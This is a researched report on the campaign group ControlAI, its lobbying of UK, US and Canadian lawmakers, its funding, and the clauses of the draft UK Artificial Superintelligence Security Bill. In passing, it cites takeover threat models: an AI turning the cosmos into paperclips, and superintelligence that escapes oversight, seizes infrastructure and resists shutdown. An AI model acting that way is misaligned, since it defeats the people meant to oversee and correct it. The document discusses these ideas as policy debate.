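# ControlAI's part in the UK and US bills to ban superintelligent AI, and who funds it

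## What was reported, and who ControlAI is

ControlAI is a London campaign group that wants governments to ban superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across most tasks. Lawmakers in the US and UK proposed such bans in September 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September. Five days later Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the UK Parliament, presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. Three claims about ControlAI soon circulated: that it wrote the UK bill, that it consulted on the US one, and that its only publicly named funder had led the first large investment round in Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude.

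### Where the claims come from

In TIME's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, published on 8 September, Perrigo (2026) reported that ControlAI "wrote the U.K. bill and consulted on the U.S. one". The commentator Sayer Ji quoted this sentence on X six days later. Ji also quoted a Wired article of 9 September, which described the UK bill as "crafted by the nonprofit organization ControlAI" and said the group "has the support of Jaan Tallinn", who co-founded Skype and invests in AI companies.

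The funding claim also circulated on Substack, but the clearest dated version is in Ji's thread of 14 September. Ji called Tallinn the "sole publicly named" funder of ControlAI and added that Tallinn led Anthropic's Series A and is an observer on Anthropic's board. Ji's description of Tallinn's funding role goes further than the sentence Ji quoted from Wired, which does not describe Tallinn as the only named backer or explain what the support consists of.

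The American conservative site RedState published Becker (2026), *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push*, on the day of Ji's thread. Townhall, another American conservative site, followed on 15 September with Bolt (2026), *Bernie Sanders’ Anti-AI Bill Wasn't Actually Drafted in the US*. The talk-radio station WCBM reprinted Bolt's article, with Ji's posts embedded, as *You Won't Believe Where Bernie Sanders’ Anti-AI Bill Was Actually Written* (2026).

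The claim about ControlAI's role in the US bill became stronger as it was repeated. Ji's thread begins by saying that the bill Sanders introduced "was drafted in London" and that ControlAI "admitted it to TIME". But the sentence Ji then quotes says that ControlAI wrote the British bill and consulted on the American one. It is in the third person, so it reads as a reporter's description rather than an admission by the group. Ji later asks Sanders and Casar whether ControlAI supplied drafting language, although the thread's opening treats this as settled. Bolt's headline repeats the stronger claim, but the article says only that "key elements" "reportedly came from London" and that ControlAI "consulted".

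ControlAI had put its draft of the UK bill online by 22 May 2026. In *UK ASI Draft Bill*, the group said that it had written the text with support from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, and that lawmakers who backed its campaign would soon introduce it. On 7 September, the day before Sobel presented the bill, the regulatory news service MLex named ControlAI as the drafter in *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026), based on a statement from ControlAI. Ji's suggestion that the group first claimed the UK bill five days after the Sanders announcement is therefore wrong by more than three months.

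Part of the funding claim was older still. In April 2023, Semafor reported in *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* that Tallinn had led Anthropic's $124 million Series A. The information about the consultation on the US bill does seem to be new. Bolt complains that Sanders and the other lawmakers behind the bill did not disclose the consultation at first, and so far the only source for it is TIME's sentence.

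The draft UK bill, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, would make it illegal to build, deploy or run superintelligent AI in the UK. The state would also monitor and restrict precursors, meaning capabilities that could lead to superintelligence, and in some cases prohibit them. The most capable general-purpose systems of the day would not become illegal merely for being advanced, so Bolt's phrase "anti-AI bill" is too broad, as is any description of the bill as a ban on advanced AI. The US proposal goes further on advanced AI. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, it would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules.

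### The group

There is little independent information about ControlAI. According to Longterm Wiki, a machine-generated reference site, it was founded in 2023 and has its origins in Conjecture, a London AI company. In April 2026, Wikipedia had only a draft article on the group, and a reviewer had told the draft's writer to remove all social media citations. Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI and is its chief executive. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, two of Conjecture's co-founders, also help lead ControlAI.

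ControlAI operates in Britain as a non-profit, which is how the law firm Pinsent Masons describes it in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. According to Bolt, it consulted on the Sanders–Casar bill through its American arm. Longterm Wiki lists ControlAI as a 501(c)(4), a US tax category for non-profits that may lobby without limit and need not name their donors publicly. Since the category exists only in American law, the label presumably applies to the American arm. The entry lists no major disclosed funders around the turn of 2026, when the group was trying to raise £1 million.

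ControlAI says it aims to stop anyone, anywhere, from creating superintelligent AI. On its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, it says it informs the public, helps people write to their representatives and briefs policymakers. By its own count, it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the US, the UK, Canada and Germany since November 2024.

Some people who share ControlAI's worry about AI dislike its methods. One critic on an online forum called the group's leadership "quite consistently deceptive" and accused it of strategically conflating existential risk from AI with other things. Miotti replied that ControlAI had talked about existential risk for years and had been "essentially the first" to raise it systematically in mainstream media. He pointed to a 2023 opinion piece in TIME that called for international coordination against that risk.

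### Superintelligence and the case against building it

There is no agreed technical test for superintelligence, and people define it in different ways. Many definitions compare AI with people. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, organised a public call for a ban, signed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among others. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) explained the term in that call as meaning AI "vastly more capable than humans". ControlAI's home page describes superintelligence as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". Miotti has also defined it by what it could do to a state. In a statement that California Insider quoted in December 2025, he described it as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability".

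The choice of definition matters for a law because, if it is based on ability, supporters of a ban still have to show that such a capable system would be dangerous. Hardly anyone will defend superintelligence if the definition includes the danger, and the debate is then about how a regulator would recognise such a system before it escaped oversight. Each bill has its own legal wording.

ControlAI argues that superintelligent AI could arrive before 2030, that nobody has a method to contain or control it, and that it could cause human extinction no matter who builds it. The group concludes that governments must prevent it everywhere, so it treats a national ban as the start of an international agreement. The AI would not have to be malicious to cause extinction. Gizmodo retells the best-known illustration, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI given the mundane task of making paperclips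 wipes out humanity while turning the cosmos into a paperclip factory, because people are in the way of its goal and it is too capable for them to stop. ControlAI's argument depends mostly on the premise about control. The lack of a method today does not show that none will be found in time, but ControlAI uses the early date to argue that waiting for one is too risky.

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, challenges this directly in a 2026 essay that Gizmodo also quotes. His answer to the safety risks is to spread the technology as broadly as possible, so that everyone has "the ability to direct it". On this view the danger is a monopoly. A ban could make that worse, because whoever ignored it would have the only such system, while wide distribution would give everyone else a counterweight. The reasoning is sound if people can direct these systems. ControlAI's premise is that they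 can't, in which case distribution creates more places where something can go wrong. So the policy disagreement starts from a technical one, about whether superintelligent AI could be steered. A more cynical objection is that the alarm benefits AI companies. Gizmodo observes that they have turned "superintelligence" into a marketing word, and Bolt had argued on 4 September that Sanders's bill amounted to free advertising for the firms it attacked. That may be right about who gains from the alarm, but it doesn't settle whether the alarm is justified.

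### Drafting, advising and endorsing

Much of the confusion in the September coverage comes from running together different kinds of involvement in a bill.

ControlAI wrote the text of the UK bill before the bill had a sponsor. On the page for its *Campaign Statement*, the group told parliamentarians that it had prepared "a full draft bill" with the help of parliamentary lawyers and presented it to No. 10, the prime minister's office, and it invited them to put the bill forward. In an endorsement on ControlAI's page about its UK work, the actor Stephen Fry urged MPs to introduce "ControlAI's Bill" as a private member's bill, which is one brought in by a member who is not a minister. Sobel, writing for PoliticsHome in July, called it "my bill". Both descriptions are right, because ControlAI wrote the text, but only a member of Parliament could introduce it, and Sobel is politically responsible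 for it.

ControlAI says it advised on a 2026 amendment, championed by Sobel, that would let the government order UK data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, 11 MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says the amendment defines superintelligence as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Miotti used almost the same words in December 2025, so ControlAI seems to have supplied the amendment's central definition, though it describes its role as advising.

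TIME's phrase about the American bill, "consulted on", could mean a single telephone call or several pages of suggested text. ControlAI may have supplied some of the wording, but the phrase is not enough to show that it wrote the bill.

Endorsing a proposal means supporting it publicly, which doesn't require helping to write it. ControlAI lists more than 125 UK lawmakers as supporters of its campaign statement, which warns that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security. The statement asks for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", but not for a prohibition. Just over 70 MPs and peers later urged the prime minister to back Sobel's bill, so citing the larger figure would overstate support for the bill.

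### Timeline, May to December 2026

- **By 22 May:** ControlAI had its draft UK bill on its website.
- **July:** Sobel set out the case for the bill on PoliticsHome. On 30 July Fortune (2026) reported that more than 125 UK lawmakers backed ControlAI's campaign to have superintelligence recognised as a security threat.
- **3 September:** Sanders and Casar announced what Sanders's office called "forthcoming legislation". OpenAI released its Astra model the same day, and its president, Greg Brockman, said that it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).
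- **7 September:** ControlAI released a statement with the draft bill attached, and MLex named the group as its drafter.
- **8 September:** Sobel presented the bill. The government would not back it because a ban was not the "right approach", MLex reported. TIME published Perrigo's article on both bills.
- **9 September:** Wired reported that ControlAI had crafted the UK bill and had Tallinn's support.
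- **14 and 15 September:** Ji posted the thread on X, and RedState and Townhall ran their articles. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported the parliamentarians' appeal to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, and the government's refusal.
- **23 September:** Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, as reported in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026). TIME published an opinion piece the same day by ControlAI's founder, Miotti (2026), *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*.
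- **25 September:** Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reported that the US bill carried prison terms of up to 20 years.
- **8 October:** The UK government was still struggling to agree on how far AI rules should go and which risks they should address, wrote Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.
- **1 December:** Sanders and Casar were still pressing for their bill after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation to slow advanced AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

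## ControlAI's campaign in Westminster before the bill

ControlAI spent about a year and a half briefing British lawmakers, mostly one at a time, before it put its draft bill online. Gabriel Alfour devised the approach, which ControlAI's staff call the Direct Institutional Plan. They write specific policies against superintelligence, explain the danger to everyone with a formal role in making law, and ask each of them to take a public position. Alfour (2026) argues in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* that most policymakers have never heard of superintelligence or the extinction risk, and that most AI policy groups act as if politicians already knew the case and needed persuading.

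### From a cold email to a signature

ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it began. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025), one of its policy advisers, describes starting with members who had a known interest in AI. This was slow, so she began writing to members without an introduction, and more agreed to meet than she had expected. If they did not answer, she wrote again, because she thought success depended on being at the top of an inbox at the right moment. Nobody got angry, and some thanked her for persisting.

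A member who agreed got a briefing of about 45 minutes, usually from two ControlAI staff. One practical reason to accept was a lack of staff. MPs typically have three to five, many of whom deal mainly with constituency work, and some peers have none. García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of the lawmakers she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, largely from using ChatGPT for basic tasks. Several said that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks.

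The briefing relies heavily on other people's authority. García Martínez advises against opening with the bare claim that AI could cause extinction, because the listener will ask how, and a campaigner lacks the authority to answer convincingly. Instead, she hands over a 2023 statement that calls the risk a global priority and lets the member read the signatories' names, which include Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. She also brings news cuttings and a YouGov poll, run with ControlAI, in which 87% of respondents wanted developers to prove that their systems are safe before release. She then compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must demonstrate safety first. When members suspect that AI executives talk up the danger to attract investment, she replies that Hinton left Google to speak out, and that some AI company employees were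 willing to forfeit millions of dollars in equity to do the same. This is an efficient way to reach someone with 45 minutes and no technical staff, but it may lead a member to trust the names more than weigh the argument.

At the end the advisers ask for an introduction to a colleague and for support for ControlAI's campaign statement. The statement, three short paragraphs long, opens by noting that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and AI company heads have called for the extinction risk to be a global priority. It then credits specialised AI with boosting growth and public services before warning about security. It presents binding regulation as a promise that the UK has yet to keep. Labour made that promise in its election manifesto, as a Labour supporter of the statement pointed out in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* in December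 2025. A Labour MP could therefore sign without departing from the manifesto.

Staffers and MPs who saw an early version of ControlAI's statement all said that nobody would sign it because it included the word "extinction", García Martínez recalls in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. ControlAI kept the word anyway. The first ten or so supporters came slowly, and the next thirty or forty joined at a steady rate as the briefings went on. After that, supporters began introducing colleagues, and members found it easier to sign once they saw people they trusted on the list.

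Constituents also put some pressure on MPs. ControlAI has a mailing list of more than 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in the UK, and encourages them to use its tool for writing to their representatives. British subscribers have sent over 10,000 emails, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, which attributes only five to ten signatures to them. García Martínez thinks the emails mattered more, because they made the issue harder for MPs to ignore. Both may be right, since an email that prompts an MP to accept a briefing would not count as the direct cause of a later signature.

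By mid-May 2025 García Martínez had briefed more than 70 lawmakers, and one in three had signed. The number of signatories passed 100 in December 2025, stood at 112 in February 2026 and reached 125 by 5 May 2026. Of those 125, 93 sit at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords. That is about 46 MPs, or 7% of the Commons. The other 32 sit in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland and have no vote on a Westminster bill. About three advisers did this work, out of a total staff of 9 to 15.

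Only some of the signatures came from briefings. ControlAI held a little over 160 meetings and persuaded about 48.5% of the politicians who did not already support it when they met, which would account for about 80 signatures at most. The other signatories presumably signed by email or had decided before their meeting. This fits García Martínez's account of support spreading between colleagues, and it suggests that later signatures required less explanation than early ones. The number of meetings is ControlAI's own figure and cannot be checked against an official record, because MPs do not have to disclose whom they meet.

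### The Effective Altruism Forum assessment

The most detailed evaluation of this outreach is *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, which a writer using the name lgonza and a co-author published on a forum about how to do the most good with money and effort. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a network that ControlAI staff helped found and that collaborates with ControlAI. Much of their data comes from ControlAI, which also had a chance to comment on the draft. The writers disclose the conflict of interest at the top and invite criticism.

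They compared ControlAI with eight British campaigns, chosen to vary in method, size and political setting. For each they estimated how many people signed up, how long it took, how many staff worked on Parliament and what advantages the campaign had at launch. Three are especially useful comparisons. The People's Pledge campaigned in 2011 for a referendum on leaving the EU. Zero Hour has sought support for a Climate and Nature Bill since 2020. The Big Ask, run by Friends of the Earth from 2005, led to the Climate Change Act. The Big Ask's sign-up figure counts signatures on an early day motion, a kind of parliamentary petition that is easy for an MP to sign.

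| Campaign | Lawmakers signed | Period | Staff working on Parliament | Signed per year | Per staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | about 3 | 94 | 31 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 12 months | 3–5 | 87 | 17–29 |
| Zero Hour | 246 | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 45 | 22–45 |
| The Big Ask | 412 | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 118 | 6–12 |

The first four columns of figures come directly from the assessment or can be derived from it, and the last is the yearly rate divided by the number of staff. According to the assessment, ControlAI's recruitment was among the fastest in the group, and it started with fewer advantages than any of the others. It had no parliamentary insiders among its founders, no celebrity supporters at launch and no established organisation behind it. All eight comparison campaigns were well known and fairly successful, so ControlAI's strong showing is not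 merely the result of comparing it with failed campaigns.

The claim about cost-effectiveness is much weaker. The assessment calls further funding for this work "likely to be among the most cost-effective interventions" for people who take the extinction risk seriously, but it gives no budget, cost per signature or any other sum of money. It also doesn't estimate how far a signature reduces the risk. The claim is based on the figure of 31 lawmakers per adviser per year, which measures how productive the advisers were.

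Even that figure falls to between six and ten per employee if everyone in the organisation is counted. The assessment also ranks direct briefing above Zero Hour's method on sign-ups per staff member, but its numbers don't settle this, because Zero Hour did better than ControlAI if it had one person working on Parliament and worse if it had two. The assessment counts from December 2024, whereas García Martínez dates the first briefings to September and systematic briefing to November. Counting from September lowers ControlAI's rate from 94 a year to about 75, which is below that of the People's Pledge.

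The writers try to allow for how much each campaign asked of lawmakers. They rate ControlAI's statement as a high-commitment request, because it concerns a novel and technical issue, and the People's Pledge as a moderate one. These ratings are debatable, because 81 Conservative MPs had to defy their party's instructions to vote for an EU referendum in October 2011, while ControlAI's statement asked the government to do something it had already promised.

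The writers point out some of the limits themselves. Many campaigns collect signatures but stall before changing policy. AI was getting so much coverage that some lawmakers might have reached the same view without a briefing. It is also hard to separate the merits of the plan from the skill of the people carrying it out. The writers add that the AI industry had at least 530 recorded meetings with ministers between late 2024 and the end of 2025, against about one for ControlAI. They concede that the comparison is not like-for-like, because companies concentrate on ministers and ControlAI on backbenchers. The gap still helps explain why ControlAI had little influence on government policy despite its many signatures.

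### The Lords debate of 29 January 2026

ControlAI says that it advises parliamentarians on "legislation, amendments, and debates". The best-documented example of its help with a debate is from the House of Lords, where Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked the government what plans it had to propose an international moratorium on developing superintelligent AI. According to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, he opened by thanking ControlAI "for the support it is giving me". Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, also thanked the group, but neither peer said what the support was.

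In her speech, Foster described superintelligence as systems capable of "outsmarting experts, compromising our national security and upending international stability". The last two phrases closely match Miotti's definition of December 2025. ControlAI may have supplied the wording directly, or Foster may have picked it up from a briefing. Peers routinely draw on outside groups for material, and both speakers acknowledged the help in the chamber.

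Hunt argued that rivals had agreed treaties in worse times, citing nuclear disarmament in the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention in the 1990s. He also took up Baroness Harding's example of human embryo research. The Warnock committee proposed a 14-day limit on experiments when scientists could keep embryos alive for only two days, so Britain had settled the moral question before the technology made it pressing. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, added the example of the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

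Most objections were about whether a moratorium could work. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher, thought it would be unenforceable and preferred a commission on the ethics of superintelligence. He also wanted consultation on a legal duty for companies to open their models to safety testing. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, considered a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because the Trump administration would obstruct it. Her party colleague Lord Markham disputed the comparison with nuclear weapons. He said they require enriched uranium and large facilities that other countries can see, and North Korea acquired them anyway. Superintelligence would be easier to hide, he argued, so a one-sided moratorium would only restrain the countries that obeyed it. This is a serious difficulty for a national ban, but less so for the international agreement Hunt was asking about.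 Such an agreement would still need a way to detect cheating, and Hunt did not propose one.

Five of the ten members who spoke before the minister supported a moratorium or a prohibition. The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, committed to neither. She said that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use, and declined to speculate about future legislation. Debates of this type end without a vote.

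It was the second Lords debate on superintelligence within a month. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* says the group's work "sparked" both. Hunt's thanks show that ControlAI helped him with the January debate, but not whose idea the debate was.

### The "kill switch" amendment

On 18 March 2026 a group of MPs proposed the data-centre shutdown amendment on which ControlAI had advised Sobel. The amendment, NC12, would change the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Unlike a debate, which only allows questions to ministers, an amendment to a government bill becomes law if Parliament accepts it and passes the bill.

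The shutdown power would cover AI systems as well as data centres, and the Secretary of State could use it only during an "AI security or operational emergency". *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* lists three qualifying situations: a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, of serious damage to national security, or of severe large-scale harm to human life. The minister would also have to report on the possible causes of such emergencies and consider the development of superintelligent AI in that report.

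ControlAI says the amendment's definition of superintelligence could be the first in any law if the amendment passed. The amendment would not have banned any kind of AI. As the assessment describes the text, the reporting duty refers to superintelligence, but the shutdown power depends on an emergency. A minister could use that power against an ordinary AI system that threatened the electricity grid, but not against a superintelligent one that had not yet threatened anything.

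An MP who cares mainly about foreign control of data centres could back the amendment without holding any view about extinction, which probably helped it attract support from different parties. Its co-sponsors included John McDonnell, from the left of the Labour Party, and the Conservative Sir Desmond Swayne, both of whom had signed ControlAI's statement. Sobel told The Telegraph that superintelligent AI beyond human control "could rival a nuclear strike in the harm it inflicts". He also made his case in ControlAI's newsletter, under a title about British sovereignty.

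The Commons had not considered NC12 when the assessment appeared in May 2026, and there seems to be no report of a vote on it since.

### Canada and the United States

ControlAI was using the same method abroad. In Canada, one staff member met about 100 lawmakers in nine months. Miotti says in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* that the group's work led to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk. Connor Leahy and Alfour testified to the House of Commons ethics committee in December 2025, Miotti did so in March 2026, and Leahy appeared before a Senate committee in April. Witnesses from other organisations, including the Future of Life Institute, also took part. In the US, where Leahy leads the work, ControlAI says it has briefed more than 100 "members of Congress and staff" since mid-2025. Most of these seem to have been staff, since the assessment counts 18 members of Congress, along with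 staff in more than 90 congressional offices. The assessment gives these totals for about nine months of work, while ControlAI's appeal for a $50 million yearly budget, *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, gives the same totals for five months.

### The dispute over candour

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI safety community argues, has called ControlAI's leaders deceptive. He also accuses them of pushing people to be coy about existential risk.

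One of his examples is an early ControlAI campaign against deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos made with AI. Habryka thought the campaign exaggerated the harm and relied on cherry-picked statistics, and he suspected its real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour denied that it was misleading and said the full argument was in a report behind the campaign page. But he also acknowledges that ControlAI began with short campaigns partly to get its funding started, and that these covered many subjects besides extinction.

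Another example is a private call in 2023. Amadori, a colleague of Miotti's who was not on the call, says Alfour asked the LessWrong team to moderate two comments that Alfour found "unreasonably mean". Amadori complains that Habryka makes a sweeping accusation to a large audience, then cites small incidents when asked for evidence.

Miotti also asked for specific examples and sources, and said that Habryka had been making vague accusations for years. He listed public statements about extinction going back to September 2023, when Leahy addressed members of the House of Lords on the subject. Miotti added that the risk appears on ControlAI's home page and in a statement that more than 130 lawmakers support.

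This is a good answer to the charge of coyness, at least for the Westminster campaign, where ControlAI kept using the word "extinction" against advice. It is a weaker answer for the deepfakes campaign, because ControlAI could have been open about extinction in Westminster and still have campaigned on deepfakes, a lesser harm, for reasons it did not give. Whether it did depends on what its leaders believed about deepfakes at the time, which outsiders can't easily check.

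Another critic made a complaint that is easier to verify, about a banner on ControlAI's X account. It showed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, with the words "There's a one in four chance AI causes human extinction." Amodei had said the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation might be between 10% and 25%. The banner distorted this by using only the top of his range and changing a broad catastrophe to extinction. It dates from an earlier campaign, and the lawmakers' statement avoids the problem by keeping close to what the experts signed.

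Another Effective Altruism Forum post, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, raises a milder disagreement about tactics. It accepts that talk of extinction worked on parliamentarians but argues that such talk is the wrong way to win over the public. It also cites Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with 10,800 people in the US and UK, in which reading about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about more immediate harms.

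### What the signatures show about a ban

The lawmakers' statement is weaker evidence of support for a ban than it looks from the number of signatories, because it calls for binding regulation, which could mean licences, safety tests or a ban. Signatories do themselves claim that superintelligence would compromise security. They do not strictly have to agree with the opening, which reports what scientists and company heads have said about extinction.

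ControlAI planned it this way. According to García Martínez, ControlAI meant the statement to raise awareness and build a coalition, and the advisers turned to the case for prohibition as lawmakers came to understand the issue. Some lawmakers came to support prohibition. The Labour supporter who wrote for LabourList had separately signed an open letter calling for an international prohibition, and urged the government to make the pursuit of superintelligence illegal. But the article accurately described the hundred other parliamentarians only as supporters of binding regulation.

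Clement-Jones was less careful in the January Lords debate. He said that ControlAI's campaign was "backed by more than 100 cross-party parliamentarians", and in the next sentence that its proposals included "banning deliberate superintelligence development". Both statements were true, but anyone reading them together in Hansard could conclude that a hundred lawmakers had endorsed a ban.

Even the campaign's leading supporters can have goals other than a ban. Baroness Berger, a former Labour MP, was leading the push in Parliament by July 2026. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat*, reported that success for Berger would mean serious investment in British AI, formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, and guardrails. Berger also called for global regulation in the same interview, but Ahmed did not report a ban among her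 aims.

The September appeal to the prime minister is a better measure of support for a ban, because it asked for an international agreement prohibiting superintelligence. Fewer people signed it than signed the statement, but the statement's other signatories do not necessarily oppose a ban. Some may never have received the request, and others may want to see a workable treaty first.

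## The UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

ControlAI's draft bill has 42 clauses. It would make it a crime to build superintelligent AI in the UK, restrict several things that could lead to it, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban.

### From ControlAI's draft to Sobel's bill

The bill that Sobel called "my bill" in July 2026 is the one ControlAI drafted. In his PoliticsHome article, *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, he says he will table a bill in September to outlaw building superintelligent AI in Britain and to seek a worldwide agreement against it. Those are the main aims of the draft that ControlAI had put online by 22 May. Sobel mentions ControlAI only as the group whose call for binding regulation he supports, so readers would not have learned from the article that ControlAI wrote the text.

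ControlAI credits the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg with "support", which could mean anything from a few comments to whole clauses. The May text has the form of an act of Parliament, but it was not quite ready to become one. Clause 20, for example, sets fines for an offence under clause 13(7), but the offence is in 13(9), and 13(7) covers how often ministers must review a document. A few other cross-references are also wrong, though such errors are easy to fix.

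Sobel introduced the bill in the Commons on 8 September 2026 and presented it as a matter of sovereignty. Pinsent Masons reported him as saying that superintelligent AI would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", able to seize critical infrastructure and resist attempts to shut it down. He told MPs that "we need to take back control", the slogan of the campaign to leave the EU.

Parliament does not seem to have published a full text of Sobel's bill, so it is hard to say how far it differs from ControlAI's May draft. An MP can introduce a bill with only a title and a one-sentence summary. UK Parliament's page for the *Regulatory Impact Assessments Bill*, from the same session, has no text, and according to that page this is common before drafting is complete. The definition of superintelligence that Pinsent Masons quoted in September matches the May draft except for one word,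 "capability" instead of "capabilities". The law firm's summary of the offences, the penalties and the international duty also fits the draft. The name may have changed slightly, since Stan (2026), in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*, calls it the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, without "Security". The clauses below are those of the May draft.

### The definition

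Clause 2 defines an AI system as one that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify in advance, which would cover even a spam filter. Clause 3 narrows the bill to superintelligence. A system qualifies if it "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

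The clause's definition of superintelligence includes no measure of intelligence, unlike the usual one, which compares AI with people. An AI that outperformed every living mathematician would be legal if it posed no threat to the state. A system that could disable military networks might be illegal even if it could do nothing else. The clause also does not require the AI to act on its own, so a perfectly obedient system seems to count if its owner could use it to overpower the police.

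A prosecutor would struggle to prove that a system fits this definition, because the danger is part of it. Nobody could safely test whether an AI can defeat the army, and a test showing that it can would come too late. The draft tries to avoid this problem by punishing the work that leads to such a system and by regulating its precursors.

### The prohibition

Clause 7 creates two offences. The first is intentionally engaging in activities designed to develop a superintelligent system or to facilitate its development. The second is engaging in activities "with reckless disregard" for the risk of doing so. Clause 9 adds offences of intentionally deploying or operating such a system. These clauses bind the Crown, so the armed forces and intelligence services would not be exempt.

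A developer could not defend against a charge of the intentional offence by citing the expected benefits, a voluntary safety code, or the fact that the work was a by-product of other research. The last exclusion matters because general-purpose AI gets better at many things at once.

Clause 7(2) extends the prohibition further by treating any activity designed to produce a "material improvement" in a precursor skill as facilitating superintelligence. One of these skills is the ability to break into computer systems without meaningful human direction. A British security company that trained an AI to do this, to help clients find weaknesses in their own systems, would seem to commit the main offence even if it had no interest in superintelligence. The draft has no exception for defensive work.

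The recklessness offence could also apply to ordinary AI developers. It requires that there was a substantial risk and that a person either failed to consider it properly or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same expertise would not have. Under clause 8, the risk is presumed to be substantial whenever the work led to a material improvement in a precursor skill. A company training a new general-purpose model in the UK could trigger that presumption by accident if the model was better at hacking than its predecessor. Prosecutors would still have to show that going ahead was unreasonable. Training successors to existing models in Britain would therefore be legally risky, although the existing models would stay legal.

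### Three kinds of precursor

The draft divides precursors into resources, skills and accelerants, and treats them with increasing severity.

| Precursor | What the draft names | What it requires or forbids | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Compute, meaning the capacity of specialised AI chips | Large suppliers must record and report who uses it | Civil penalty |
| Skills | Hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology, all with little human direction | Developers must take precautions against improving them | Fine, at a level set by regulations |
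| Accelerants | Automated AI research and development | Nobody may intentionally pursue it | As for building superintelligence |

The rules on compute resemble the checks that banks make on their customers. The minister would designate suppliers, starting with those that provide a significant share of the country's compute. Each designated supplier would keep a register of its customers, how much compute they use and, where known, what they use it for. Every supplier, designated or not, would have to tell the government if it suspected that a customer was breaking the law.

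For skills, the minister would write regulations on how to train AI. Developers would have to filter training data to remove material likely to improve the listed skills, and make sure training does not reward the behaviour. They would also have to look for abilities that seem harmless but could carry over to the listed skills. This would be difficult, because the ability to write good software carries over to hacking almost by definition. The minister would have to explain to Parliament why the precautions were adequate and went no further than necessary, and review that explanation at least every six months.

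The ban on automated research is the provision that conflicts most with what AI companies now do. *Burnham* (Self, 2026) quotes a letter in which the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, told the prime minister that companies are "now using AI to build their next models". Under clause 6, research counts as automated if an AI determines or materially influences its objectives, designs or methods, and no human specified or approved them before each material stage. A company could therefore comply by having a person approve every stage, though it is unclear whether that person would have to understand what they were approving.

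Much of this depends on regulations that ministers would have to write after the bill passed. The draft sets no compute threshold and no test score at which a skill becomes dangerous. It also sets no deadline for ministers to name automated research as an accelerant, and the offence would have no effect until they did. This flexibility is sensible in a field that changes every few months, but a hostile or slow government could leave large parts of the act without effect.

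### Who would enforce it, and how

The draft bill puts the Home Secretary in charge of enforcement and creates no new regulator. The Home Secretary could delegate enforcement to a public authority but would remain responsible for it. The Home Office oversees policing and domestic security, so this choice fits ControlAI's argument that superintelligence is a security threat.

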